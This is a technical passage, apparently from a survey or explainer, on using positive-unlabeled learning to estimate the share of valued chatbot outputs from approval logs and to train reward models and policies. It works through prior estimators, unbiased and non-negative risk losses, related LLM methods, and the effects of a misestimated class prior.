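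Kato and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the loop converges to the largest possible share from any starting point above it. With limited data, the loop can fail if it starts far too high. When they started at 0.9 and the true share was 0.2, the classifier tended towards predicting 1 for everything. Their algorithm detects this and restarts from a slightly lower value.

In 2021, Garg and colleagues developed a more elaborate loop for images and text, where older estimators often fail. Applied to approvals, it works as follows.

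1. Split the approved and unlabeled outputs into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train a classifier to tell approved outputs from unlabeled ones. Their experiments used 100 passes through the data for this step.
3. Score the held-out outputs. For each possible threshold, divide the share of unlabeled outputs above it by the share of approved outputs above it. Choose the threshold at which this ratio plus an allowance for sampling error is lowest, and take the ratio as the estimate of π.
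4. Rank the unlabeled training outputs by how much they resemble approvals, and set aside the top fraction π.
5. Train for one more pass, using the approvals as positives and the remaining unlabeled outputs as negatives.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the training error stops changing.

Step 3 alone is called *best-bin estimation*. Step 2 has to come before the loop because early estimates of π are often close to 1, and using them would set aside nearly all the unlabeled data.

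In the running example, the best threshold separates the two types, and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.667. Step 4 then sets aside all of type A and a third of type B. The remaining negatives are all type B, so the classifier separates the types more sharply. The next estimate is still 0.667 because some users disliked type A outputs, and more training can't change that.

The allowance for sampling error also stops the method from using small groups. If the developer holds out half of the example log and asks for 90% confidence, the allowance is about 0.041 divided by the share of approvals above the threshold. That is 0.055 for type A, but 4.1 for the always-valued unit conversions imagined earlier, which supplied 1% of approvals. The method would therefore ignore the one group that could reveal the true share. Such a group would have to supply roughly a third of all approvals to be chosen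 over type A.

Garg and colleagues tested the loop on data in which half of the unlabeled examples were positive. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated share, so 0.026 means 2.6 percentage points.

| Task | Full loop | Best bin alone | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | TIcE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
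| Photographs, two groups of five classes | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| Photographs, dogs or cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 |

The comparison gives an advantage to best-bin estimation alone and to Elkan and Noto's method, because the researchers used the true labels to find the best time to stop training for those two. A developer with an approval log could not do this. However, the choice of classifier matters a great deal. The photograph results come from a ResNet, a network designed for images. With a simpler network, the loop's error on the two groups of five classes was 0.225.

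The film reviews are the closest of these tasks to chatbot outputs, but they are an easy case. The collection leaves out lukewarm reviews, so a good classifier can find many that are almost certainly positive. The researchers also chose the labeled positives at random, which guarantees constant propensity. An error below one point on that task is therefore weak evidence of how well the loop would do on a log of hearts.

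### Correcting the upward bias

Two methods try to get below the top of the range. Regrouping, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2020, accepts a small error in order to avoid a larger one. It picks a group of outputs that look very much like approvals and counts all of them as valued, including those that users did not value. What remains of the other class contains nothing from that group, so irreducibility holds by construction. The estimate then aims at

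π + (1 − π) × (the group's share of outputs that users did not value).

If the group is type A, its share of those outputs is 5,000 out of 40,000, or 0.125. The target is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.65, slightly closer to the truth than 0.667.

In practice, the developer doesn't know which of the group's outputs users didn't value. Yao and colleagues approximate the regrouping by copying the 10% of unlabeled outputs that most resemble approved ones into the approved sample, then running an ordinary estimator. Suppose the developer uses 3,000 approved and 3,000 unlabeled outputs. Copying 300 type A outputs raises type A's share of the approved sample from 75% to 77.3%, which lowers the estimate to 0.5 / 0.773, or 0.647.

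The two samples should be similar in size, as they were in the experiments. Copying a tenth of the full log would add 10,000 type A outputs to only 3,000 approvals, and the estimate would drop to 0.531.

The size of the correction is also arbitrary. Copying 5% would give 0.656 and copying 20% would give 0.632, and the log provides no basis for choosing between them. If the true share were 0.667, which fits the same log, regrouping would lower a correct estimate by two percentage points.

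Regrouping modestly reduced the average error of all five estimators that Yao and colleagues tested on nine real datasets, although it made the estimates worse on some of them. The average error fell from 0.117 to 0.111 for KM2 and from 0.311 to 0.297 for Elkan and Noto's method. For AlphaMax, which estimates the share by finding where the likelihood begins to drop, it fell from 0.116 to 0.100. This was the lowest average error, but at ten percentage points it is still larger than the bias in the running example.

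Zhu and colleagues (2023) correct the bias with outside information. If a survey shows that users value 90% of type A outputs, the developer randomly deletes 10% of the type A outputs from the unlabeled sample, runs any of the estimators above, and multiplies the result by the fraction of the sample that remains. In the running example, this leaves 95,000 outputs, of which 45,000 are type A. The estimator returns (45 / 95) / 0.75 = 0.632, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.6.

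The procedure also works with upper limits on the value probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues prove that using them never increases the bias. The procedure therefore suits a developer who can check only some kinds of output, for instance because the available experts know only one subject.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended these methods to new settings. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, consider a developer who has an old log with approvals and new traffic without any. They assume that valued outputs and the others each look the same as before, and that only their proportions have changed. Their estimator has an explicit formula and an error bound that a developer can calculate from the data. In experiments on 11 datasets, it did at least as well as its competitors.

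But the estimator needs the old share as an input, which the researchers get from KM2. Suppose type A falls from 50% to 37.5% of traffic in the running example. Given the correct old share, 0.6, the formula returns a new share of 0.4. Given 0.667, it returns 0.5, so the error grows from 6.7 points to 10. The assumption is also doubtful after a model update, which changes both what the outputs look like and how many of them users value.

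*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) includes an algorithm that estimates the label frequency. It keeps a list of classifiers that remain plausible given the approvals, finds examples that all of them mark as positive, and measures how often those examples receive a positive response. This works if a classifier on the list can separate the classes perfectly. In the running example, users approve some outputs of both types, so the only rule based on type that fits the approvals is that users value every output. The algorithm would therefore estimate the label frequency c as 0.03 and the share of valued outputs π as 1.

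Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) proposed an independence test that replaces irreducibility with a different assumption, but few chatbot logs are likely to have the features it needs.

### Asking about a random sample

Bekker and Davis note that a small sample with both kinds of label can supply the class prior instead. For a product log, the developer would draw outputs at random, ask the users who received them whether they were satisfied, and count the answers. This *audit* requires neither irreducibility nor constant propensity. If n users answer, the 95% margin of error is about

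1.96 × √(π(1 − π) / n).

At π = 0.6, 400 answers give a margin of 4.8 percentage points and 1,000 give 3.0. A margin of one point would take about 9,200. The margin hardly depends on the size of the log, so 400 answers are about as informative for a product with a billion outputs as for one with 100,000. In the running example, 400 answers would usually be enough to show that 0.667 is too high, which no number of additional approvals could show.

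Dividing the sample by type makes it more efficient. With 200 answers about each type, the margin of error for the overall share falls from 4.8 points to 3.8, because the mix of types no longer depends on chance. The audit also produces a value probability for each type.

A developer willing to assume constant propensity can reduce the number of answers needed further by asking only about type A and applying Zhu and colleagues' correction. With 200 answers, the margin of error for π would be about 3 points, including the chance variation in the approvals. A random sample of all outputs would need 1,000 answers to match that. But the corrected estimate will be wrong if users approve type A more readily than type B, a difference that doesn't affect the estimate from the random sample.

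These margins are valid only if the sample is random and the answers are independent. A question that appears a minute after each response misses people who gave up and closed the tab. Several answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each user rates five outputs and the correlation between one user's answers is 0.2, 400 answers give about as much information as 220 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 6.4 points.

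A more serious problem is that many users will not answer. Suppose the developer asks about 4,000 outputs, 60% of which satisfied their users, and that 12% of satisfied users reply but only 8% of dissatisfied ones. The developer receives 416 answers, of which 288, or 69%, are positive. If the two response rates were reversed, 50% of the answers would be positive. Asking more people in the same way would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the bias.

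The developer can calculate how far nonresponse could bias the estimate. If 10% of users reply and 60% of them are satisfied, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, ignoring sampling error, depending on how many of the other users are satisfied. If 80% reply, the range narrows to between 48% and 68%. Asking 500 people and following up persistently is therefore better than asking 5,000 once.

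People who do answer may not be truthful. Bekker and Davis cite research suggesting that surveys may underestimate smoking by up to 47% because some smokers deny it. Chatbot users have less to hide, but some may say they were satisfied out of politeness or to dismiss the question. If a tenth of dissatisfied users did so, an audit of the example product would report 64%.

Hired raters always answer, but they judge somebody else's conversation. They can't tell whether a recipe worked or whether the user already knew the answer. If users valued 60% of outputs, and raters approved 90% of those and 40% of the rest, the raters would approve 70% of outputs overall. Raters could all make the same mistake, so close agreement among them would not mean the estimate was accurate.

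A developer can correct for this by having the raters judge some outputs whose users also answered. Once the two rates are known, the calculation is

(0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.6.

The correction doubles the margin of error because it divides by 0.5. With 400 ratings, the margin would be about 9 points, plus the uncertainty in the two rates.

### Which to use

If the developer can reach users and most of them answer, an audit is the best choice. Four hundred answers are enough if an error of five percentage points would not change any decision. If only some kinds of output can be checked, the developer can combine the answers about those kinds with the log, provided that constant propensity is plausible.

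A purely statistical estimate makes sense for an old log whose users can't be contacted, but only if the developer can name a kind of output that almost everyone values. The log should contain hundreds of approvals of that kind of output, and there should be some reason to think that users approve it about as readily as other outputs they value. Running several estimators does not replace this evidence. Penalised matching, the kernel method and best-bin estimation all give 0.667 in the running example because they all estimate the top of the same range.

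If neither method is available, the developer should state a range and train with each endpoint. In the running example, the range is 0.03 to 0.667, unless outside knowledge raises the lower limit. If constant propensity is also in doubt, the upper limit rises to 1.

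## Choosing the training loss

Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to minimise a *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. An approval log has no labels for outputs that users did not value, so the developer must decide what to use instead. The losses below all assume constant propensity. The method that Wang, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead lets the chance of approval depend on the kind of output.

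As before, r(x) is the reward model's score, and σ(r(x)) is the value probability it predicts. The usual choice for a classifier is the *logistic loss*:

- ℓ⁺(x) = −log σ(r(x)) for an output with a positive label;
- ℓ⁻(x) = −log(1 − σ(r(x))) for an output with a negative label.

A prediction of 0.9 therefore costs 0.11 if the user valued the output and 2.30 if not.

### Counting silence as disapproval

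The simplest method gives every approved output a positive label and every unlabeled output a negative one. In the running example, 4.5% of type A outputs then have positive labels. If the model predicts p for type A, its average loss on that type is

−0.045 log p − 0.955 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.045. This is why the method learns c · v(x), as Elkan and Noto showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008).

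The method keeps the ranking, but its predictions of 0.045 and 0.015 are too low. It also shrinks the gap between raw scores. A probability p corresponds to a score of log(p / (1 − p)), so the true value probabilities correspond to scores of 2.20 and −0.85, a gap of 3.04. The scores learned from the log are −3.06 and −4.18, a gap of 1.13. A developer who used them as rewards without adjusting the KL penalty would get a policy that favors type A much less strongly.

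Dividing the predictions by c restores the scale, but sampling error can push the result above 1. With c = 0.05, for example, a prediction of 0.055 would give a value probability of 1.1. A developer who knows c can avoid this by building it into the model. The predicted chance of approval becomes c · σ(r(x)), and the loss is −log(c · σ(r(x))) for approved outputs and −log(1 − c · σ(r(x))) for unlabeled ones. σ(r(x)) can never exceed 1, and with enough data it approaches v(x).

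### The unbiased risk

Most research on positive-unlabeled learning takes a different route, which starts from the loss a developer would use if all the labels were available. The average loss over all outputs is called the *risk*. With H the distribution of valued outputs and G the distribution of those users did not value, it is

R = π × (average ℓ⁺ over H) + (1 − π) × (average ℓ⁻ over G).

The approvals are a sample from H, but the developer has no sample from G. The mixture identity F = πH + (1 − π)G, where F is the distribution of all outputs, supplies what is missing. Rearranged, it says that (1 − π)G = F − πH, and averages of the loss obey the same equation:

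(1 − π) × (average ℓ⁻ over G) = (average ℓ⁻ over F) − π × (average ℓ⁻ over H).

Substituting this into the risk gives

R = π × (average ℓ⁺ over H) + (average ℓ⁻ over F) − π × (average ℓ⁻ over H).

Every term is now an average over outputs the developer has. The first term raises the scores of approved outputs. The second lowers the scores of all outputs, including those users valued. The third cancels this lowering for the valued outputs, using the approved outputs to represent all of them.

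In the running example, each approval represents 20 valued outputs: the approved one and 19 that drew no reaction. The formula in effect adds 20 positive examples for every approval and removes 20 negative ones. Type A has 2,250 approvals, so it gets 45,000 positive examples, and its 50,000 negative examples fall to 5,000. The best prediction is 45,000 / 50,000, or 0.9. Type B gets 15,000 positive examples and keeps 35,000 negative ones, which gives 0.3. Both predictions are correct if the developer used the correct π.

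With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, this formula gives the same answer as dividing the simple method's predictions by c. It extracts no extra information from the log, but it estimates the fully labeled risk directly, so a developer can use it to evaluate a model as well as to train one. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that for any fixed model, its average over repeated samples equals the true risk.

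Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, credit du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama with the first unbiased version in 2014 and a more general one in 2015. The two versions suit different kinds of loss, which matters for a reward model.

The 2015 version works with the logistic loss, for which ℓ⁺(x) − ℓ⁻(x) is simply −r(x). The risk then shortens to

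R = (average ℓ⁻ over F) − π × (average r over H).

When a model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, this function is convex, so an optimiser can find its lowest point without getting stuck in a higher local minimum.

The 2014 version requires a symmetric loss, meaning that ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ always add up to 1. The risk becomes 2π × (average ℓ⁺ over H) + (average ℓ⁻ over F) − π. As *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) points out, this is ordinary classification of positive against unlabeled examples, with a weight of 2π on the positives. But no symmetric loss is convex, and the common ones don't produce probabilities. Under the *sigmoid loss*, where ℓ⁺(x) = 1 − σ(r(x)) and ℓ⁻(x) = σ(r(x)), an output with value probability v has an expected loss of v + (1 − 2v)σ(r(x)). This is linear in σ(r(x)), so the best σ(r(x)) is 1 when v is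 above one half and 0 when v is below it. The model learns that most users value type A and most do not value type B, but not what fraction of users value each. Kiryo and colleagues chose this loss because its gradient is never zero, so standard gradient methods can minimise the risk. A developer who needs value probabilities should use the logistic loss.

The unbiased risk can be surprisingly efficient. According to Kiryo and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that learning from positives and unlabeled data has a tighter error bound than learning from positives and labeled negatives when

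π / √n₊ + 1 / √nᵤ < (1 − π) / √n₋,

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabeled and negative examples. With 3,000 approvals and 100,000 logged outputs, the left side is 0.0141. The log therefore has the better bound unless the developer could replace the unlabeled outputs with more than about 800 known to have disappointed users. An endless supply of unlabeled outputs would raise that figure only to about 1,300, because the number of approvals would then be the limit. The comparison is between upper bounds on the error, and it holds only for symmetric losses and models of limited flexibility.

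### Why the estimate goes negative

The second and third terms of the unbiased risk together estimate (1 − π) × (average ℓ⁻ over G), which cannot be negative because losses are never negative. But the estimate is a difference between two sample averages, and a neural network is flexible enough to make the subtracted average very large, which can push the estimate below zero.

Suppose a network memorises the 3,000 approved outputs in the running example, giving each a score of 10 and every other output a score of −10. The average ℓ⁻ is then about 10 for the approved outputs and almost zero for the rest. The first term is close to zero, the second is about 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, and the third is about −0.6 × 10 = −6, so the estimated risk is about −5.7. With scores of 100 and −100 it would be about −57, and training can keep lowering it without limit by making the scores more extreme. Yet the network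 has learned nothing about which outputs users value, and it gives low scores to 57,000 outputs that satisfied someone.

A language model that reads the whole text can distinguish nearly all outputs, so it can memorise which ones were approved. A model that gave each type a single score could not, because raising the score of approved type A outputs would also raise the score of unlabeled type A outputs.

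Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. During training, the estimated risk fell below zero, while the risk on test images ended up higher than that of a network trained on 100 positive and only 50 negative examples. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also notes that the estimate can fall far below zero, and bases its loss on the fix Kiryo and colleagues proposed.

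Their repair is to stop the difference at zero:

R = π × (average ℓ⁺ over H) + max{0, (average ℓ⁻ over F) − π × (average ℓ⁻ over H)}.

Networks train on small batches of examples, so the algorithm checks the difference separately for each batch:

1. Draw a batch of approvals and a batch from all traffic, and compute the difference.
2. If it is zero or more, take an ordinary training step on the unbiased risk.
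3. If it is negative, take a step that raises the difference, which partly undoes the memorising.

The algorithm has two optional settings, one that allows slightly negative differences and one that shortens the step in the third case. Kiryo and colleagues used neither in their main experiments.

The repair introduces a bias. Whenever chance makes the difference negative, the new formula replaces it with zero and never makes the opposite adjustment, so on average the estimate is too high. This bias shrinks very fast as the data grow. For a fixed model, the probability that the difference is negative is at most

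exp(−2(a / L)² / (π² / n₊ + 1 / nᵤ)),

where a is the true value of the difference and L is the largest possible loss on one output. The bias is at most πL times that probability. Take a = 0.1, L = 1 and 100,000 logged outputs. With 100 approvals the bias is at most about 0.002, and with 200 it is at most about 0.00001. Small batches add more, because the average of the batch values, each stopped at zero, is at least as large as the value for the whole dataset. A batch of 100 outputs from the example log would contain only about three approvals, so developers usually have to draw the approvals separately in larger numbers.

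In experiments on digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and a synthetic dataset, with 1,000 labeled positives each, the unbiased risk overfitted every time. The non-negative version did not overfit, and it beat ordinary training with a few hundred labeled negatives on three of the four datasets and matched it on the newsgroup posts.

A floor of zero is still low for a reward model. In the running example, the correct value probabilities give a difference of about 0.24, because even a perfect model cannot predict which type A outputs will disappoint someone. The repair has no effect until the difference falls to zero, so the network can memorise until then, making its predictions overconfident. Classifying digits as even or odd is a more forgiving test, because every image has one right answer and the correct difference is close to zero. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should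 therefore also use standard precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping.

### When the unlabeled outputs are the leftovers of one log

The formulas above require an average over all traffic. Among the 97,000 outputs that drew no reaction, the valued share is (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ), or 0.588, compared with 0.6 across all traffic.

Using these leftovers with π = 0.6 makes the unbiased risk subtract slightly too much. The predictions that minimise it become 0.914 for type A and 0.295 for type B, which is a small error. But if users approved half of everything they valued, type A would make up only 39% of the leftovers, while the formula would subtract valued type A outputs equal to 45% of traffic. The negative examples for type A would then have a total weight below zero, so the risk would fall without limit as the score for type A rose, even for a model that memorised nothing.

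Changing π to 0.588 in the formula doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives 0.895 and 0.289, the probabilities calculated earlier for outputs known to have drawn no reaction. A reward model has to estimate the probability before anyone has had a chance to react.

Wang and colleagues derive the right correction. All traffic is a mixture of the leftovers, with weight 1 − cπ, and the approvals, with weight cπ. Splitting the average over F in this way turns the risk into

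R = π × (average ℓ⁺ over H) + (1 − cπ) × (average ℓ⁻ over leftovers) − (1 − c)π × (average ℓ⁻ over H).

In the running example, the last two weights are 0.97 and 0.57, and the best predictions are again 0.9 and 0.3. The developer needs no extra input, because c is the approval rate divided by π.

Putting the approvals back among the unlabeled outputs, as mentioned earlier, has exactly the same effect and works with any two-sample method. The approved outputs then appear twice, once as positives and once as part of traffic. They have to go back in their natural proportion, 3 for every 97 leftovers. Merging equal batches of approvals and leftovers would create traffic in which half the outputs had been approved.

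On one task with photographs, the correction raised the accuracy of the unbiased method from 80.2% to 85.9% and that of the non-negative method from 82.0% to 85.5%. Once both were corrected, the unbiased method did as well as the non-negative method, which was designed to replace it. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each model that scored best on held-out data, which probably prevented the worst of the overfitting that Kiryo and colleagues had seen.

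### Training without a class prior

All the methods so far need π or c to produce value probabilities. A developer can't fit π together with the scores by minimising the unbiased risk, because this leads to π = 1 and a model that predicts users value everything. Chen and colleagues point this out, and they designed their 2019 method to avoid using the class prior, π.

Let Φ(x) be the model's guess at the value probability. If the guess were right, the valued outputs would be distributed as F reweighted by Φ, that is, as Φ(x)F(x) divided by the average of Φ over F. The approvals show how valued outputs are really distributed. The method picks the Φ that brings the two distributions as close together as possible, measured by the KL divergence. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on Φ, this divergence equals

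log(average of Φ over F) − (average of log Φ over H).

The first part penalises high values of Φ across traffic in general, and the second rewards high values on approved outputs, so a model can't do well by giving everything a high score. Both parts are averages over data the developer has, and neither contains π.

In the running example, the correct guess of 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of −0.131, but so do the guesses of 0.45 and 0.15 and of 0.045 and 0.015. Multiplying Φ by any constant adds the same amount to both parts of the formula, and the two amounts cancel. The loss therefore determines only that users are three times as likely to value type A as type B, which the approval rates already showed, and not how likely they are to value either type.

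Chen and colleagues set the scale by dividing every prediction by the largest one. This assumes that users are certain to value some kind of output, and using an anchor set requires the same assumption. In the example, the division gives 1 for type A and 0.333 for type B, which average 0.667. Estimators of the class prior return the same figures when they assume irreducibility. The method therefore still relies on the assumption, but in the last line of the algorithm rather than in a separate estimation step.

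The division also makes every prediction depend on the highest-scoring output. If the network scores one strange response twice as high as any other, the value probabilities of all the others drop by half. A developer could divide by a high percentile instead, but that would assume that a larger group of outputs is sure to satisfy.

With few approvals, a flexible network tends to give high values only to outputs close to the approved ones. Chen and colleagues counter this by blending a random approved example with a random unlabeled one and penalising the model if its prediction for the blend doesn't fall between the values for the two examples. The penalty compares logarithms, so it is larger for predictions that are too low than for those that are too high. They developed the technique on inputs such as images, which can be averaged pixel by pixel. For text, a developer would have to blend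 the numerical representations inside the network.

The developer can choose the strength of this penalty, and the other training settings, by comparing the same loss on held-out approvals and traffic. In their experiments on three small tabular datasets, the method was more accurate than the unbiased and non-negative methods in almost every case when those used estimated class priors. The non-negative method came close when given the exact class prior. It is also a two-sample method, and on one photograph task, Wang and colleagues found it was right only 56% of the time when trained on leftovers, and 77% after the correction.

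### Uses in language models

Three recent methods train language models in settings that resemble an approval log, though only the first uses the mixture identity.

#### Other users' writing as unlabeled data

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a model to one person's style. They have that person's past writing, such as reviews or headlines, but no examples of what the person would reject. Other people's writing is a poor substitute for those examples because much of it would also suit this person, so their method, C-BPO, treats it as unlabeled rather than as rejected.

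The method has no separate reward model. As in Direct Preference Optimization, the score of a text is β times the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The losses ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are logistic losses on that score minus a shifting midpoint, and the quantity to minimise is

The training loss is (average ℓ⁺ over the user's texts) + 1/(1 − α) × max{0, (average ℓ⁻ over others' texts) − α × (average ℓ⁻ over the user's texts)}.

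This is the non-negative risk with π replaced by α, the degree of overlap between this user's preferences and other people's. It also gives the two classes equal weight, whatever their true shares. In the running example with α = 0.6, the best predictions would be 0.857 and 0.222, which are in the right order but not equal to the value probabilities.

Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on five writing tasks, scoring each text by how many words it shared with what the user had written. On abstracts of scientific papers, C-BPO scored 0.398, compared with 0.378 for ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts. Jung and colleagues' method, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, scored 0.373 when other people's texts were counted as thumbs-down. On all five tasks, C-BPO did better than ordinary fine-tuning and Jung and colleagues' method did slightly worse. This is fairly direct evidence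 that counting unlabeled text as bad harms the results and that the subtraction in C-BPO corrects this.

The personalisation data are weaker evidence about approvals. Other people's texts do not literally contain a sample of the target user's, so the overlap α is a setting that the researchers estimate from how similar the users' histories are. The best α was higher when the other users resembled the target user, as the theory would suggest. The scores measure resemblance to a person's writing, but a user might be more satisfied with something they would not have written. A product log fits the mathematics better because its traffic really is a mixture of valued and other outputs.

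#### One strong answer per prompt

Companies that run small models on their own computers often can't afford human ratings. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) get one answer to each prompt from a stronger model and treat it as a positive example. The small model then writes several responses, which count as unlabeled because some may be just as good as the stronger model's answer.

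The small model rates each of its responses with the strong answer in view, and also rates the strong answer itself. Let m be a response's rating minus the strong answer's. The response receives a weight proportional to

σ(γm) × exp(m / τ),

where γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour the best responses. The weights for one prompt add up to 1. Training brings the small model's relative probabilities for the responses into line with these weights, while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

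The method resembles positive-unlabeled learning only in that it does not treat an unlabeled response as a failure. It uses no class prior and subtracts nothing. Kou and colleagues prove that the weights keep the order of the ratings, but the accuracy of the ratings depends on the small model. Because the weights always add up to 1, two equally rated responses each get a weight of one half, whether both are excellent or both are useless.

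A larger model judged the results against answers from GPT-4o. On geometry problems, a small Qwen model won 72% of comparisons after this training, compared with 61% after fine-tuning on the strong answers alone. The method also outperformed that fine-tuning on all the other tasks, which were writing, counting problems and questions about images. A developer could replace the strong answer with an approved response, but only for the 3% of prompts in the example log that have one.

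#### Training on approvals alone

The last option drops the unlabeled outputs altogether. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, start from the goal of maximising the probability that a response succeeds. When the only evidence is a set of accepted responses, their derivation reduces to

maximise the average of log p(response | prompt) over the accepted responses,

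where p is the policy's probability. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted responses.

A reward model trained only on approvals could give every output an enormous score. A policy can't do this, because its probabilities for the possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. For the same reason, the derivation needs no KL penalty for accepted responses. Learning from rejected responses does need one, because a policy can avoid a bad response in many ways, most of which are also bad.

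Under constant propensity, the approved responses to a prompt are distributed like the valued ones. Suppose that, for every prompt, the model in the running example is equally likely to write a type A or a type B response. After training on a large number of approvals, it would write type A 75% of the time, and users would value 75% of its outputs instead of 60%. These figures do not depend on π or c. If the developer then collected new approvals from the improved model and trained again, type A would rise to 90% and the valued share to 84%. Training again on the old approvals would not raise either share, because only 75% of those approvals are for type A responses.

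Abdolmaleki and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 500,000 prompts. For each batch, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human comparisons marked the best two as accepted and the other two as rejected. Training on accepted responses alone was stable and raised the reward, but training on both accepted and rejected responses raised it faster. Because the reward model accepted two responses to every prompt, acceptances were far more plentiful than approvals in a product log.

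In a robot stacking task with fewer good examples, rejections mattered much more. Training on accepted actions alone earned a reward of 27, barely above the 24 from imitating all the recorded actions, good and bad. Combining imitation with rejections earned 77, and adding accepted actions raised that to 93. The researchers had built the dataset to make the effect strong, but accepted actions alone did poorly because there were few of them, and a log with a 3% approval rate has the same weakness.

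### Inputs and results

The table assumes constant propensity and enough data. The last column gives the predictions for the running example's types A and B, whose true value probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3.

| Loss | Required inputs | What it recovers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as disapproval | Approvals and leftovers | c · v(x), so the ranking; v(x) if the developer also knows c | 0.045, 0.015 |
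| Unbiased risk, logistic loss | Approvals, all traffic, π | v(x), unless a flexible model memorises the approvals | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Non-negative risk, logistic loss | Approvals, all traffic, π | v(x), with less risk from memorising | 0.9, 0.3 |
| One-log correction | Approvals, leftovers, π | The same as the loss it corrects | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Variational loss | Approvals, all traffic, and a kind of output that users always value | v(x) divided by its highest value | 1, 0.333 |
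| C-BPO | One user's texts, other users' texts, overlap α | A policy adapted to that user | 0.857, 0.222 (with α = 0.6) |
| Positive-unlabeled distillation | Prompts, one strong answer to each, the model's own ratings | A policy that favours the responses it rates highest | – |
| Approvals alone | Approvals | A policy that writes more valued outputs; no reward model | – |

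## What a wrong share does to the reward

To train with the unbiased logistic loss, a developer has to assume a value for the share π (the class prior), and in the running example any value from 3% to 66.7% is consistent with the log. The harm from a wrong share depends on how the developer uses the scores. Assuming half the true share makes a pass/fail filter reject everything, but it has little effect if the developer uses the predicted probabilities as rewards.

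### The model learns k times the value probability

With the correct share, each approval represents 20 valued outputs, but if the developer assumes a share of 0.3, it represents only 10. The 2,250 approvals for type A then count as 22,500 positive examples and leave 27,500 negative ones, so the best prediction is 0.45 instead of 0.9. For type B, it is 0.15 instead of 0.3. Both predictions are half the true value probability because the assumed share is half the true share.

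The same thing happens for any prior ratio k, the assumed share divided by the true one. With unlimited data, the average loss on outputs of kind x becomes

−k·v(x) · log σ(r(x)) − (1 − k·v(x)) · log(1 − σ(r(x))).

This is the ordinary logistic loss for a kind of output that a fraction k·v(x) of users value, so it is minimized when σ(r(x)) = k·v(x).

Kato and colleagues proved an equivalent result in 2018. Their formula for the best prediction is the assumed share times H(x)/F(x), where H is the distribution of valued outputs and F is the distribution of all outputs. Their paper doesn't cover the consequences for filters and rewards below. Those come from applying the formula to the running example and assuming constant propensity and a model flexible enough to score each kind of output separately.

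The minimum exists only when k·v(x) is below 1. If the developer uses Elkan and Noto's estimate of 0.8, k is 1.33. Type A then gets 60,000 positive examples, and its 50,000 negative examples fall to −10,000. The loss changes with the score r(x) at the rate σ(r(x)) − k·v(x). For type A this is σ(r(x)) − 1.2, which is always negative because σ(r(x)) cannot exceed 1, so training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by raising type A's score.

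This starts to happen at k = 1 / max v, here 1.11, which corresponds to an assumed share of 0.667. That is also the top of the range that fits the log, and it is exactly the point that estimators relying on irreducibility are designed to find. These estimators give the best kind of output a satisfaction probability of 1, which makes its score infinite even when that probability is correct and k is 1. Chen and colleagues' method has the same effect because it divides every prediction by the largest one.

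The problem is milder if the developer builds the label frequency c into the model by predicting the chance of approval as c · σ(r(x)). If the assumed c is too low, type A's score still rises without limit, but more and more slowly, and the loss stays finite.

### Filters

Suppose a filter passes an output if the model predicts that more than half of users would value it. With a wrong share, the output passes only if k·v(x) exceeds 0.5, so the real threshold is

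v(x) > 1 / (2k).

At k = 0.5, an output would need a value probability above 1, so nothing passes. At k = 2, anything above 0.25 passes. A k of 2 is impossible in the running example, because the developer would have to assume that users value 120% of outputs. It could occur for a product if users value 30% of outputs and the developer assumes 60%.

For the two types in the example, the filter tolerates a lot of error in the assumed share. Type A passes if the assumed share is above 0.333, and type B never passes, since even a share of 1 gives it a prediction of only 0.5. A filter that requires 70% satisfaction tolerates less error, because it rejects type A once the assumed share falls below 0.467.

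Moving the threshold has the same effect as changing how heavily each of the two kinds of mistake counts. If the developer assumes a share of 0.36, k is 0.6 and the real threshold is 0.83. Someone would choose that threshold deliberately if they thought passing an unsatisfactory output was five times as bad as rejecting a satisfactory one.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error*, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2018) proved a related equivalence for a class prior that actually changes between training and use. If the new prior is known, adapting the classifier to it is the same problem as weighting false positives and false negatives differently.

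### Probabilities as rewards

To see how a reward affects the policy, consider a model that can answer a prompt with either a type A or a type B response. Setting the derivative of the usual objective, with its KL penalty of weight β, to zero shows that the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β).

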